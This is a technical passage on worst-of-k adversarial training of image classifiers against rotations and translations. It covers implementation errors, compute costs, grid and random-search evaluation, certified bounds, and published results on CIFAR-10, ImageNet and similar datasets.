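The easiest serious mistake is to compare the losses of whole batches instead of individual images. PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns the average loss over the batch by default, so a programmer may transform a batch of 64 images ten times and keep the version with the highest average. This code runs without errors and looks like worst-of-10, but it makes one choice for all 64 images instead of one for each. It can discard a very damaging rotation of one image because the other 63 happened to get easy transformations in that version.

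The printed pseudocode for Model-based Robust Training does this. It draws separate parameters for each image, adds up the losses over the batch, and replaces all the stored parameters if the sum is the highest so far. The paper's prose describes the correct procedure, which chooses parameters separately for each image. Robey's thesis repeats both the pseudocode and the prose. The two procedures are very different, and the experiments may have used either. The published results came from whichever one the released code implements.

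A calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that the losses on random copies of an image are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that losses on different images are independent. Choosing the worst of ten copies for each image raises the average training loss by 1.54σ. When the program chooses between whole batches of 64, it compares averages, which vary much less because high and low losses cancel out. Their standard deviation is σ/√64, or σ/8, so the highest of ten is only 0.19σ above the mean. For a batch of m images, the increase is

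$$\frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The effect on failures is similar. The next table gives the expected share of updates that train on a misclassified copy when the program selects by the number of errors and all 64 images in a batch have the same failing share p.

| Method | p = 1% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random augmentation | 1% | 20% |
| Worst of 10 whole batches | 3.2% | 28% |
| Worst of 10 for each image | 9.6% | 89% |

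Whole-batch selection is much closer to random augmentation than to worst-of-10, though it takes as much computation as worst-of-10. Larger batches weaken it further, and with 256 images the increase in loss is about 0.1σ. More draws barely help. With a batch of 64, 50 draws give only 0.28σ, and matching the 1.54σ of correct selection would take around 10^34 draws. Someone who ran an experiment with this error could easily conclude that k hardly matters.

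The calculation depends on the losses being independent. If the program applies the same angle and shifts to the whole batch, and the same settings are hard for many images, the losses rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.25 between images, choosing the worst whole batch raises the loss by 0.79σ, compared with 0.19σ for independent losses. This is still only about half the increase from choosing the worst transformation for each image.

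Sharing the random transformations across a batch is much less harmful than sharing the choice of the worst one. A program can apply the same ten transformations to every image in the batch, which may be faster, and then pick the worst one for each image separately. The ten transformations are still random for any one image, so the average gradient is the same as with separate draws. The gradient may be noisier, because an unlucky set of ten affects the whole batch.

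The opposite mistake is to pool all 640 copies and train on the 64 with the highest losses. Difficult images then appear several times in the batch, and easy ones drop out. This resembles online hard example mining, a method from object detection that trains on the hardest examples in each batch. Gong and colleagues distinguish that method from MaxUp, which looks for difficult versions of every image instead of giving more weight to difficult images.

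The program avoids both mistakes if its loss function returns one value per image (`reduction="none"` in PyTorch) and it takes the maximum over the ten draws for each image. Recording which draw the program chose for each image provides a simple check. In a correct run with separate draws, a batch of 64 will nearly always include choices from most of the ten passes. If all 64 choices come from the same pass, the program is selecting whole batches.

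### Counting the cost

The compute needed for a training step depends mainly on the number of forward and backward passes. Let c be the ratio of the compute for a backward pass to that for a forward pass. This ratio is usually about 2, because the backward pass computes two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its input, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass.

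An ordinary step costs 1 + c. Worst-of-k needs k forward passes and one backward pass, so relative to an ordinary step it costs

$$\frac{k+c}{1+c}$$

This assumes that the backward pass can use stored results from the scoring pass. The chosen copy isn't known until all k copies are scored, so the program would have to store the results for all of them, which takes about k times the memory. Discarding the results and running the chosen copy again is usually better, though it raises the compute ratio to (k + 1 + c)/(1 + c). The program can also switch from evaluation mode to training mode for the second run.

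| Search | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 2, chosen copy run again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random augmentation (no search) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Worst-of-20 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Full grid of 775 points | 388 | 259 | 259 |

A full grid search takes about 65 times as much computation as worst-of-10 if c is 2, and about 70 times as much if c is 1. If a worst-of-10 run takes a day, the same run with grid search takes more than two months. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps, with 64 original images per step. In that run, worst-of-10 scores 51 million copies, and grid search would score about 4 billion.

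Grid search slows training by a factor of between a third and a half of the number of grid points. This is less than Engstrom and colleagues estimated, because the search adds only forward passes, while an ordinary training step also includes a backward pass.

Worst-of-k also takes less compute than training on all k copies because it needs fewer backward passes. Averaging the loss over ten copies takes ten forward and ten backward passes, or ten times the compute of an ordinary step, while worst-of-10 takes about four times the compute.

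These figures exclude the time spent transforming the images. Rotating a small image takes little time compared with running a large network. If each transformation takes as long as a forward pass, though, worst-of-10 takes 5.5 times as long as random augmentation instead of 4 times (at c = 2, without the second run). A learned generator can be much slower than a small classifier, and the ratio then approaches k because nearly all the time is spent making the transformed copies.

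The draws don't depend on the network's weights, so the CPU can prepare the next batch's copies while the GPU works on the current one. Several GPUs can also share the scoring. If ten GPUs each score one draw and the chosen copy is then run again, a worst-of-10 step would take only about a third longer than an ordinary step, ignoring communication. The total computation would be the same as on one GPU.

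### Comparing the count with reported costs

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training increases computation by "a factor of roughly six". According to a footnote, they counted ten forward passes and one backward pass in place of one of each. If both kinds of pass take the same computation, the ratio is 11/2, or 5.5, and running the chosen copy again makes it exactly 6. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass (c = 2), which is more typical, the ratio with that extra run is a little over 4. Six is therefore a cautious estimate when the transformations themselves take little computation.

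Gong and colleagues describe the extra time for MaxUp as slight. By this count, a step with four copies and c = 2 takes twice the compute of an ordinary step, or 2.3 times if the chosen copy runs again. That is little compared with most adversarial training, but a doubling is hard to call slight. They are right that the extra memory can be small.

Yang and colleagues measured running times on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti GPU and plotted accuracy against hours of training for k = 1, 10 and 20. They write that raising k to 20 gives diminishing returns while requiring "∼3× more training time", but they don't name the baseline. The sentence comes right after a comparison of k = 1 with k = 10, so the natural reading is three times the training time of worst-of-10.

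The number of passes can't explain that ratio, because going from 10 draws to 20 multiplies the passes by (20 + c)/(10 + c), which is less than 2 for any positive c. Slow image transformations can't explain it either, because doubling the draws at most doubles the time spent on them. For the total time to triple, some part of it would have to grow faster than k, which could happen if the larger search no longer fit in memory.

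The baseline is more likely to be k = 1. The two example methods add a consistency penalty, an extra loss term that penalizes different outputs for an image and its transformed version. Each update therefore runs both versions forward and backward, which takes as much compute as 6 forward passes at c = 2. Worst-of-20 adds 20 forward passes for the search, making 26 in all, or 4.3 times the compute at k = 1. If "3× more" means three times as much on top of the original, the total is four times the original, which is close to this count. If it means three times in total, the search ran somewhat faster than the count predicts. That is also plausible, because a small network processing 64 small images probably doesn't use the GPU fully, and extra copies then take less time than their number suggests.

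The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.7 for worst-of-10 with a consistency penalty, compared with 4 for worst-of-10 alone. The search adds ten forward passes in both cases, but the penalty doubles the compute for the ordinary step. The ratio therefore depends on how much compute the rest of the training step takes, and a ratio measured with one method doesn't apply to another.

### Using the search for only part of training

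The worst-of-k search doesn't have to start at the first step. When Gong and colleagues train a network from scratch, they use ordinary augmentation for the first five epochs and then switch to MaxUp. Early in training, the network's outputs are close to arbitrary, so the highest loss is a poor predictor of which transformations will be difficult later. A short warm-up saves little time, though. If a worst-of-10 step takes 4.3 times as long as an ordinary step, five epochs of warm-up in a run of 100 reduce total training time by about 4%.

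Fine-tuning a trained network saves much more computation. To make their ImageNet experiments less demanding, Gong and colleagues applied MaxUp for only a few epochs to networks that had already finished ordinary training. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a family of smaller networks for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. They fine-tuned EfficientNet, a larger design, for five epochs at 0.0001, with its batch-normalization parameters fixed. At 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, 20 epochs of MaxUp take about as much as 47 ordinary epochs at the same image size, and five take about as much as 12.

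Training normally for 100 epochs and then fine-tuning with worst-of-10 for 20 more takes about as much compute as 187 ordinary epochs, compared with 433 for using worst-of-10 in all 100 epochs. If a trained network is already freely available, as many now are, only the fine-tuning takes compute.

But MaxUp's results don't show that this fine-tuning is enough for robustness to rotations. Gong and colleagues designed the method mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and these experiments used CutMix as the transformation. A network that fails on most rotated images may need larger weight changes than 20 epochs at a very low learning rate can make. Anyone using the shortcut should compare grid accuracy before and after fine-tuning and, if possible, train one smaller network with the search throughout to see how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

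## Measuring whether the trained model is robust

A test has to search harder than the training did. A network trained on the worst of ten draws may cope with whatever ten draws usually find and still fail elsewhere in the transformation set. For rotations and shifts, a reasonable procedure runs from the cheapest measurement to the most expensive:

1. Measure natural accuracy on the whole test set.
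2. Measure random accuracy on the same images.
3. Measure grid accuracy on the usual 775 points.
4. Repeat the grid search with several times as many points on a subset of perhaps 1,000 images. If accuracy falls noticeably, refine the grid again.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 775-point grid takes at most 7.75 million forward passes, about 15% of the number the worst-of-10 search takes in a training run like that of Yang and colleagues. The program can skip an image's remaining grid points once the model misclassifies it.

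Any tuning should use separate validation images. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of their consistency penalty by grid accuracy on the test set, which probably makes the scores of methods using the penalty too high. The effect should be small, since a wide range of strengths worked about equally well.

### Why worst-of-10 is too weak as a final test

Engstrom and colleagues ran three attacks on the same networks: 200 steps of gradient ascent, worst-of-10 and the 775-point grid. The table shows accuracy under each attack, in percent.

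| Network | No attack | Gradient ascent | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

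Testing only with worst-of-10 overestimates how robust the augmented CIFAR-10 network is to rotations and shifts. The network classifies four in five images correctly under worst-of-10, but only three in five when tested on the grid. The difference comes from images that the network misclassifies under only a small share of the transformations, which ten random draws usually miss.

Gradient ascent takes far more computation than trying ten random transformations, and it finds fewer errors because it gets stuck at low local maxima of the loss. On the augmented ImageNet network, accuracy under gradient ascent was slightly higher than on unmodified images. The ascent starts from a random transformation, and this network is more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.6%) than on unmodified ones.

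A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with spatial PGD, one of them with a consistency penalty. The network without the penalty had the higher accuracy under a spatial PGD attack, 89.9% against 88.2%, but the lower accuracy on the grid, 69.7% against 77.7%. They call the accuracy under the gradient attack a "very loose upper bound".

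A test is especially likely to overstate robustness when it uses the same search as training. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020), a small student project, trained MNIST networks with worst-of-10. They scored 96.8% against worst-of-10 but 87.2% against the grid search.

### What a grid can miss

Grid accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. Every grid point belongs to the transformation set, so an error at any of them is a real failure, but a network that labels an image correctly at all 775 points may still mislabel it somewhere between them.

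To see how much this matters, Yang and colleagues tested some of their networks again on a grid of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each shift and 75 angles. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28% with worst-of-10 training, and from 75.89% to 74.58% with a consistency penalty added and unmodified images included in each batch. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, and by less than one point on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ranking of the three methods they compared stayed the same on every dataset.

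The usual grid seems adequate for comparing methods that differ by several points, but on CIFAR-10 it overstated the accuracy of all three methods by at least 1.3 points. Both grids have to be run on the same trained networks, because elsewhere in the paper the same method scores 71.17% on the 775-point grid, a difference of 0.8 points, which is more than a third of the effect of refining the grid.

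It also helps if the finer grid contains the coarser one. Ten evenly spaced shifts from −3 to +3 pixels don't include zero, so a 7,500-point grid that uses them leaves out the unmodified image. Nine shifts along each axis and 61 angles give 4,941 points, which include all of the original 775. Accuracy then can't rise on the finer grid, and a subset of the images is enough to measure any fall quite precisely. On 1,000 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but if 2% of the images switch from correct to wrong, the standard error of that change is only about 0.4 points.

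#### Which spacing to refine first

The grid is coarser for shifts than for rotations. On CIFAR-10, neighboring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart, while rotating an image by 2 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 0.6 pixels. On ImageNet, neighboring shifts are 12 pixels apart, while a 2-degree rotation moves the middle of an edge by about 5 pixels.

Twelve pixels is a large distance, since even a one-pixel shift can change a model's label. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) searched for such one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet images. They found one for 13.6% of the images with ResNet-50 and for 6.6% with DINOv2, a much larger model trained on a huge image collection. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that grids miss failures on ImageNet. They tested a ResNet-50 under rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. Their directed, box-splitting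 search lowered accuracy to 46%, compared with 49% for a grid search, and needed only about 1,200 forward passes per image.

A model can score well on a test grid because its design matches the grid's spacing. Michaeli and Soudry tested a small vision transformer built to give the same output after any whole-pixel shift in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. It kept all of its 68.4% natural accuracy on a grid of whole-pixel shifts but dropped to 62.9% on a half-pixel grid. The unmodified design scored slightly higher on the half-pixel grid than on the whole-pixel one (52.9% against 50.9%), so the half-pixel test isn't harder in general.

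#### Testing the parameters together

Testing rotations and shifts separately takes less computation than testing their combinations, but it can overstate a model's robustness to the two together. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 79.0% of images correctly under every shift on the grid and 76.3% under every rotation, but only 58.9% under every combination.

*Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that bilinear interpolation creates interactions of this kind even for very small changes. The response of a network's output can contain terms such as |a + b|, where a and b are two transformation parameters. Varying each parameter alone gives |a| and |b|. Adding these predicts a response of 2 at a = 1 and b = −1, where the true response is 0. So knowing the separate effects exactly may not be enough to predict the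 joint effect. In a search on CIFAR-10, transformations selected using the joint response changed 51 labels, compared with 41 for those selected using the separate responses.

### Empty pixels at the image border

Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of its content out of the frame and leaves some pixels empty. A network may fail because of either effect, and such a failure would be weak evidence of how it handles a tilted object.

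Engstrom and colleagues controlled for lost content by using a black canvas that keeps the whole image in the frame, and they trained separate networks for this setting. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy with the canvas was 6.6% for ordinary training and 63.6% for random augmentation, compared with 2.8% and 58.9% without it. Lost content therefore seems to account for only about four or five points. On ImageNet, the ordinary network did much worse with the canvas (15.4%) than without it (31.4%), so cropping can't be the main cause of failure there.

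The other control changes how the software fills the empty pixels. These are results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with random augmentation, in percent.

| Filling in training | Random accuracy, black | Random accuracy, mirror | Grid accuracy, black | Grid accuracy, mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 91.1 | 87.7 | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Mirror image | 88.4 | 91.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Either, at random | 91.0 | 91.3 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

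For the network trained with black filling, switching to mirror filling costs 3 points of random accuracy and 19 points of grid accuracy. Some of the robustness that the grid measures is therefore robustness to rotation with one particular border. A sensible check is to repeat the grid test with a filling that training never used. (These figures shouldn't be mixed with those in the attack table. The ordinary network scores 8.1% on the black-filled grid here and 2.8% there. The 8.1% matches the first version of the paper, so the padding results may date from then.)

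Real cameras don't produce empty pixels. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new scenery enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss reproduce this by resizing each image to 256 pixels and moving a 224-pixel crop window inside it. The same approach works for rotation if the original is large enough, which means about 370 pixels wide for 30-degree rotations and 10% shifts of a 224-pixel crop. CIFAR-10 images don't have this extra margin, so the approach doesn't work for them.

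One network in their comparison, AFC, is designed to be unaffected by shifts in which pixels re-enter at the opposite edge. Under realistic shifts, its label could still change on 2.7% of images at a shift size of one pixel and on 12.3% at nine pixels. These figures count any change in the label, whether or not the original label was correct. A model that gave every image the same label would score perfectly, so the figures aren't comparable with grid accuracy.

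### When there are too many parameters for a grid

Barbany Mayor's larger transformation set adds a shear and two scale factors to the rotation and shifts, for six parameters in all. With 31 angles and five values for each of the other parameters, the grid would have 96,875 points, and testing 10,000 images would take nearly a billion forward passes.

The simplest substitute for finding the true worst case is random search with a much larger budget than training used. In Barbany Mayor's experiments with six parameters, a model trained with worst-of-10 sampling had 75.9% accuracy against the worst of ten random draws and 39.6% against the worst of a hundred. It takes both scores to see that accuracy was still falling steeply as the number of draws grew. The true worst-case accuracy could therefore be far below 39.6%.

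It is better to report the whole curve of accuracy against the number of test draws, and this takes only one run. Suppose the program tries N random transformations of an image and the network fails on m of them. The chance that k of those draws, picked at random, include no failure is

$$\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Averaging this over the test images gives the expected worst-of-k accuracy for every k from 1 to N, where k = 1 gives random accuracy. A logarithmic axis suits k, because each extra draw lowers the expected accuracy by less than the one before.

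Engstrom and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of such a curve. Their augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 90.9% on one random draw and 79.9% on the worst of ten, a fall of 11 points for a tenfold increase in draws. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would reach 59.1% at 775 draws, and the network's accuracy under the 775-point grid search was 58.9%. Grid points aren't random draws, so the close match is partly luck. But these numbers don't suggest that the curve had begun to flatten at ten draws.

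Even a flat curve doesn't rule out rare failures. If a network makes no errors in N random draws, the share of transformations that cause an error is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. The same draws can be used to estimate the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of the transformation set, a tolerance like the one Robey uses. This share is worth reporting as an intermediate measure between random accuracy and the worst result found, particularly where no attacker chooses the transformation.

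#### Combining several searches

A curve can also flatten because the search is stuck. Barbany Mayor tried an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the best setting found so far and keeps those that make the network do worse. Against an ordinary MNIST network, accuracy stayed at about 38% after either 10 or 100 steps. Ten independent draws reduced accuracy to 27%, and the grid reduced it to zero. Someone who ran only the evolution strategy might have concluded from the matching results at 10 and 100 steps that it had found the worst case.

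Different searches miss different failures, so a careful test uses several. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends following a grid search with a random search of the same number of points, to catch failures that lie off the grid. Directed search is worth adding once there are more than two or three parameters. When Wang and colleagues added scaling to rotation and shift, their directed search lowered the model's accuracy to 46% with about 1,300 forward passes per image. Random search lowered it to 49% with 8,000 passes, and grid search took 100,000 to reach 46%.

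Gradient ascent can also be useful here, although it performs poorly on rotations. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that ten gradient steps from each of five starting points beat a grid search on combinations of several kinds of image change, with much less computation. This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' results, because their grid covered only three parameters and was fairly dense. With more parameters, a grid small enough to be practical leaves wide gaps.

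The results should be combined image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly in every search. Taking the lowest accuracy from any one method would overlook images that the network misclassifies only under another method.

### Bounding accuracy from below

A test that searches for harmful transformations gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many searches it combines. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no transformation in a continuous range changes the label. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method, Super-DeepG. For each pixel, it samples the brightness at several angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them. The brightness could cross the lines between samples, so Super-DeepG also bounds how fast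 the gap between the brightness and each line can change. If the rate is at most L, the gap anywhere in an interval of width w differs from its value at the midpoint by at most Lw/2, and Super-DeepG moves the lines outward to allow for this. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network and checks whether they guarantee that the correct label scores highest.

The share of images that pass verification is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and grid accuracy is an upper bound. The gap can be large because the verifier's pixel bounds also include images that no rotation would produce. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which covers changes of camera position and angle, a verifier certified 69% of CIFAR-10 cases for a camera roll of up to 5 degrees. It certified no road-sign cases, but it ran out of time on 178 of them, so some signs may have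 no damaging transformation.

Wang and colleagues' search gives an upper and a lower figure for large ImageNet models. For one ResNet-50 under rotation, shift and scaling, these were 54.0% and 31.1%. The lower figure is an estimate, not a proof, because it relies on the steepest change in the network's output that the search has found so far. If there is a steeper one, the figure could be too high.

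## How robustness to rotations and translations changes with k

Training on the worst of ten draws instead of one random draw raised grid accuracy on all five datasets in the two main studies. Going from ten draws to twenty added less than one percentage point.

### From one draw to ten

Engstrom and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each dataset, they compared ordinary training, random augmentation and worst-of-10. They drew the training transformations from the same set they used for testing. Yang and colleagues made the same comparison with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows grid accuracy in percent.

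| Dataset | Study | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Engstrom and colleagues | 26.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom and colleagues | 31.4 | 32.9 | 52.8 |
| SVHN | Yang and colleagues | 18.9 | 82.6 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 9.5 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 5.1 | 28.5 | 38.2 |

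Except on ImageNet, random augmentation provides most of the improvement over ordinary training, and worst-of-10 then removes from 14% (CIFAR-100) to 45% (SVHN) of the remaining failures. The worst-of-10 network misclassifies 31% of CIFAR-100 images even without a transformation. This limits how much the low scores on that dataset can improve.

The two CIFAR-10 results agree well. The gain from worst-of-10 is 10 points in one study and 13 in the other. The standard errors in Yang and colleagues' runs are only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

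The gain is larger for combined transformations than for rotations or shifts alone. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network beat the one trained with augmentation by 4 points on a grid of shifts, 5.5 on a grid of rotations and 10 on the full grid. This is partly because the full grid gives each network many more chances to fail. A single random draw is also less likely to find failures that need a particular angle and a particular shift together.

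### Why ImageNet gains the most

Worst-of-10 beats random augmentation by 20 points on ImageNet, about twice its lead on CIFAR-10, mostly because random augmentation helped so little on ImageNet. Random augmentation raised grid accuracy over ordinary training by only 1.5 points there, compared with 56 points on CIFAR-10.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested shifts and rotations separately on ImageNet. These are the grid accuracies in percent.

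| Training | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, without random cropping | 45.2 | 34.2 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 45.7 | 47.3 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 52.8 |

Random augmentation made the network much less robust to shifts, even though its training images included random shifts. This odd result suggests that the run differed from the others in some way besides k. Ordinary ImageNet training already includes random cropping, which moves the object within the frame. The augmented network scored almost the same on shifts as the network trained without cropping, so the random augmentation may have replaced the usual cropping or undone its benefit. The augmented network was also about 10 points less accurate on unmodified images than either the ordinary or the worst-of-10 network.

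Worst-of-10 training also beat random augmentation on randomly transformed images, by 4.6 points on ImageNet (73.2% against 68.6%) and by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. One would expect the opposite, because random augmentation minimizes the average loss over random transformations. The lead on CIFAR-10 could simply mean that harder training images reduce overfitting.

There is also an explanation that does involve k. Ten random draws found an error on about three quarters of the ImageNet images that the grid could make the augmented network misclassify, compared with half on CIFAR-10. If the training images were similar, worst-of-10 had more failures to learn from on ImageNet. (Some of these are images that the network gets wrong in nearly any position, and ImageNet has more of them.)

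Both explanations may be partly right. But the ImageNet result comes from a single study that doesn't report variation between runs, and its baseline looks unusually weak. The gain of 10 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 is a safer guide to how much taking the worst of ten draws improves on random augmentation that already works well.

### Training on a wider range than the test

Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13% of the image size, then tested them with the usual limits of 30 degrees and 10%. The table compares grid accuracy, in percent, for the two training ranges.

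| Dataset | Random augmentation, 30° | Random augmentation, 40° | Worst-of-10, 30° | Worst-of-10, 40° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.8 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet | 32.9 | 33.9 | 52.8 | 50.2 |

A wider training range probably helps with the most extreme combinations. When the training and test ranges are the same, a rotation of 30 degrees with a 3-pixel shift in both directions is at a corner of the transformation set, and few draws land near it. Widening the training range puts that corner well inside the set. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. With worst-of-10, the wider range raised accuracy by 2 points on the combinations, while it raised accuracy by 0.4 points on rotations alone and lowered it by 0.9 points on shifts alone.

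The disadvantage of the wider range is that many draws are transformations the test could not include. Each of the three parameters has a range a third wider than before, so only (3/4)³, or 42%, of the draws fall within the test's range. The worst of ten draws will often be outside it. On ImageNet, random accuracy fell by 1.8 points and grid accuracy by 2.5 points with the wider range, so most of the fall in grid accuracy seems to come from the network being slightly worse overall.

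Widening the range has a small effect compared with going from one draw to ten, and it can help or hurt. A slightly wider range is worth trying, and keeping only if it improves grid accuracy on validation images.

### Rotations through the full circle

*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) tested rotations over the full circle, with no translations. It used worst-of-10 training as a baseline for a method that rotates every image to a standard orientation before classifying it. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 360 whole-degree angles.

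Worst-of-10 again beat random augmentation, raising accuracy from 44.7% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10, from 82.3% to 85.0% on HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions) and from 41.0% to 42.8% on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). The HAM10000 and CUB-200 results come from fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CUB-200, fine-tuning without rotations gave only 8.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore add a lot of robustness to rotation, though random augmentation accounted for nearly all of the gain on CUB-200.

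The CIFAR-10 comparison has a flaw, because the two training methods used different interpolation. Random augmentation used nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, while worst-of-10 used bilinear. The next table shows percent accuracy over all 360 angles for each type of interpolation used in testing. Bicubic interpolation, in the last column, blends sixteen nearby pixels.

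| Training on CIFAR-10 | Nearest-neighbor | Bilinear | Bicubic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random augmentation, nearest-neighbor | 45.5 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Random augmentation, all three types | 37.0 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Worst-of-10, bilinear | 37.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 |

Worst-of-10 is ahead only when the test uses bilinear interpolation, the type used in its training. It is slightly behind with bicubic and far behind with nearest-neighbor. Its lead in the bilinear test shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.1 when it is compared with random augmentation that mixed all three types. That augmentation also left some images in each batch unrotated, so this comparison isn't perfect either. Comparisons between values of k should use the same interpolation in every run.

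An earlier version of the same work, *Training or Architecture?* (2021), compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Worst-of-10 raised the accuracy of a five-layer convolutional network from 27.1% to 51.0% with bilinear testing, but lowered it from 28.0% to 26.2% with nearest-neighbor testing. For a linear classifier, worst-of-10 gave lower accuracy than random augmentation with all three types of interpolation (14.2% against 18.3% in the bilinear test). A linear classifier is probably too simple to label most images correctly at every angle, so training it on the hardest angle pulls its weights toward cases it can't learn and makes it worse on those it can.

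### From ten draws to twenty

In this group, only Yang and colleagues varied k beyond ten. Their numerical results are for networks trained with a consistency penalty. One form penalizes the difference between the output probabilities for an image and its transformed version, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The other, logit pairing, penalizes the squared difference between the raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. The table shows grid accuracy in percent.

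| Dataset and penalty | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, KL | 73.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 71.5 (printed as 73.2) | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing, unmodified images also in the loss | 72.0 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| SVHN, logit pairing, unmodified images also in the loss | 90.5 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100, logit pairing, unmodified images also in the loss | no figure | 49.3 | 50.0 |

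Yang and colleagues' comparison of different values of k has a number that needs correcting, the 73.2% for logit pairing with one draw. Their fuller table of results with k = 1 lists 71.5% for that method and 73.2% for a version of the KL method. The natural accuracy and both standard errors printed beside the 73.2% also match the KL method exactly, so someone probably copied the wrong column. With the corrected figure, going from one draw to ten gains 4.4 points instead of 2.7, so the flattening after ten draws is sharper than in the printed comparison.

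The additional gain from 20 draws depends on the penalty. With KL it is 0.2 points, less than the standard error of the difference. With logit pairing on CIFAR-10 it is 0.8 or 0.9 points, more than twice the standard error, so it is probably real. The KL runs keep the draw whose output differs most from the output for the unmodified image, while the logit-pairing runs keep the draw with the highest loss, as worst-of-k normally does. The logit-pairing runs are therefore the better guide to the effect of k.

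With logit pairing, each doubling of the number of draws adds about 1.3 points on average between 1 and 10 draws (about 3.3 doublings), and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.9. With KL, the gain per doubling falls from 1.2 points to 0.2. Returns diminish in both cases, but robustness is still rising with logit pairing at 20 draws.

Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern for training without a penalty. Ten draws are a sensible default for most purposes, because twenty nearly double the computation needed for the search and improve robustness by at most about a point.

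### How close this comes to grid search

Nobody knows how close worst-of-10 training comes to training with a full grid search. Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. used the grid only for testing because it takes so much computation, so their results show how well worst-of-10 networks withstand a grid search attack. No other published study appears to have trained on a full grid of all three parameters.

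Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network for CIFAR-10 classified 92.4% of images correctly after one random transformation, but only 69.2% correctly at every grid point. This 23-point gap is smaller than the 32-point gap for random augmentation, but still large. The worst-of-10 gap is 20 points on ImageNet and 2 points on MNIST.

A better search might close some of this gap, as Engstrom and colleagues conjecture. But a network can classify every transformation of its training images correctly and still fail on transformed test images, so even an exact inner maximization could leave a gap. Measuring grid accuracy on a sample of training images would help to separate these explanations. If it is close to 100%, a more thorough search would find few transformations that the network still misclassifies. The published tables cover only test images.

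If accuracy levels off between 10 and 20 draws, a more thorough search might still help. Suppose the remaining failures on a training image occupy 0.1% of the transformation set. Ten draws would include one of them about 1% of the time and 20 draws about 2% of the time, so both runs would almost always train on other transformations. Accuracy would look flat, even though a grid search fine enough to catch those failures could still improve the network.

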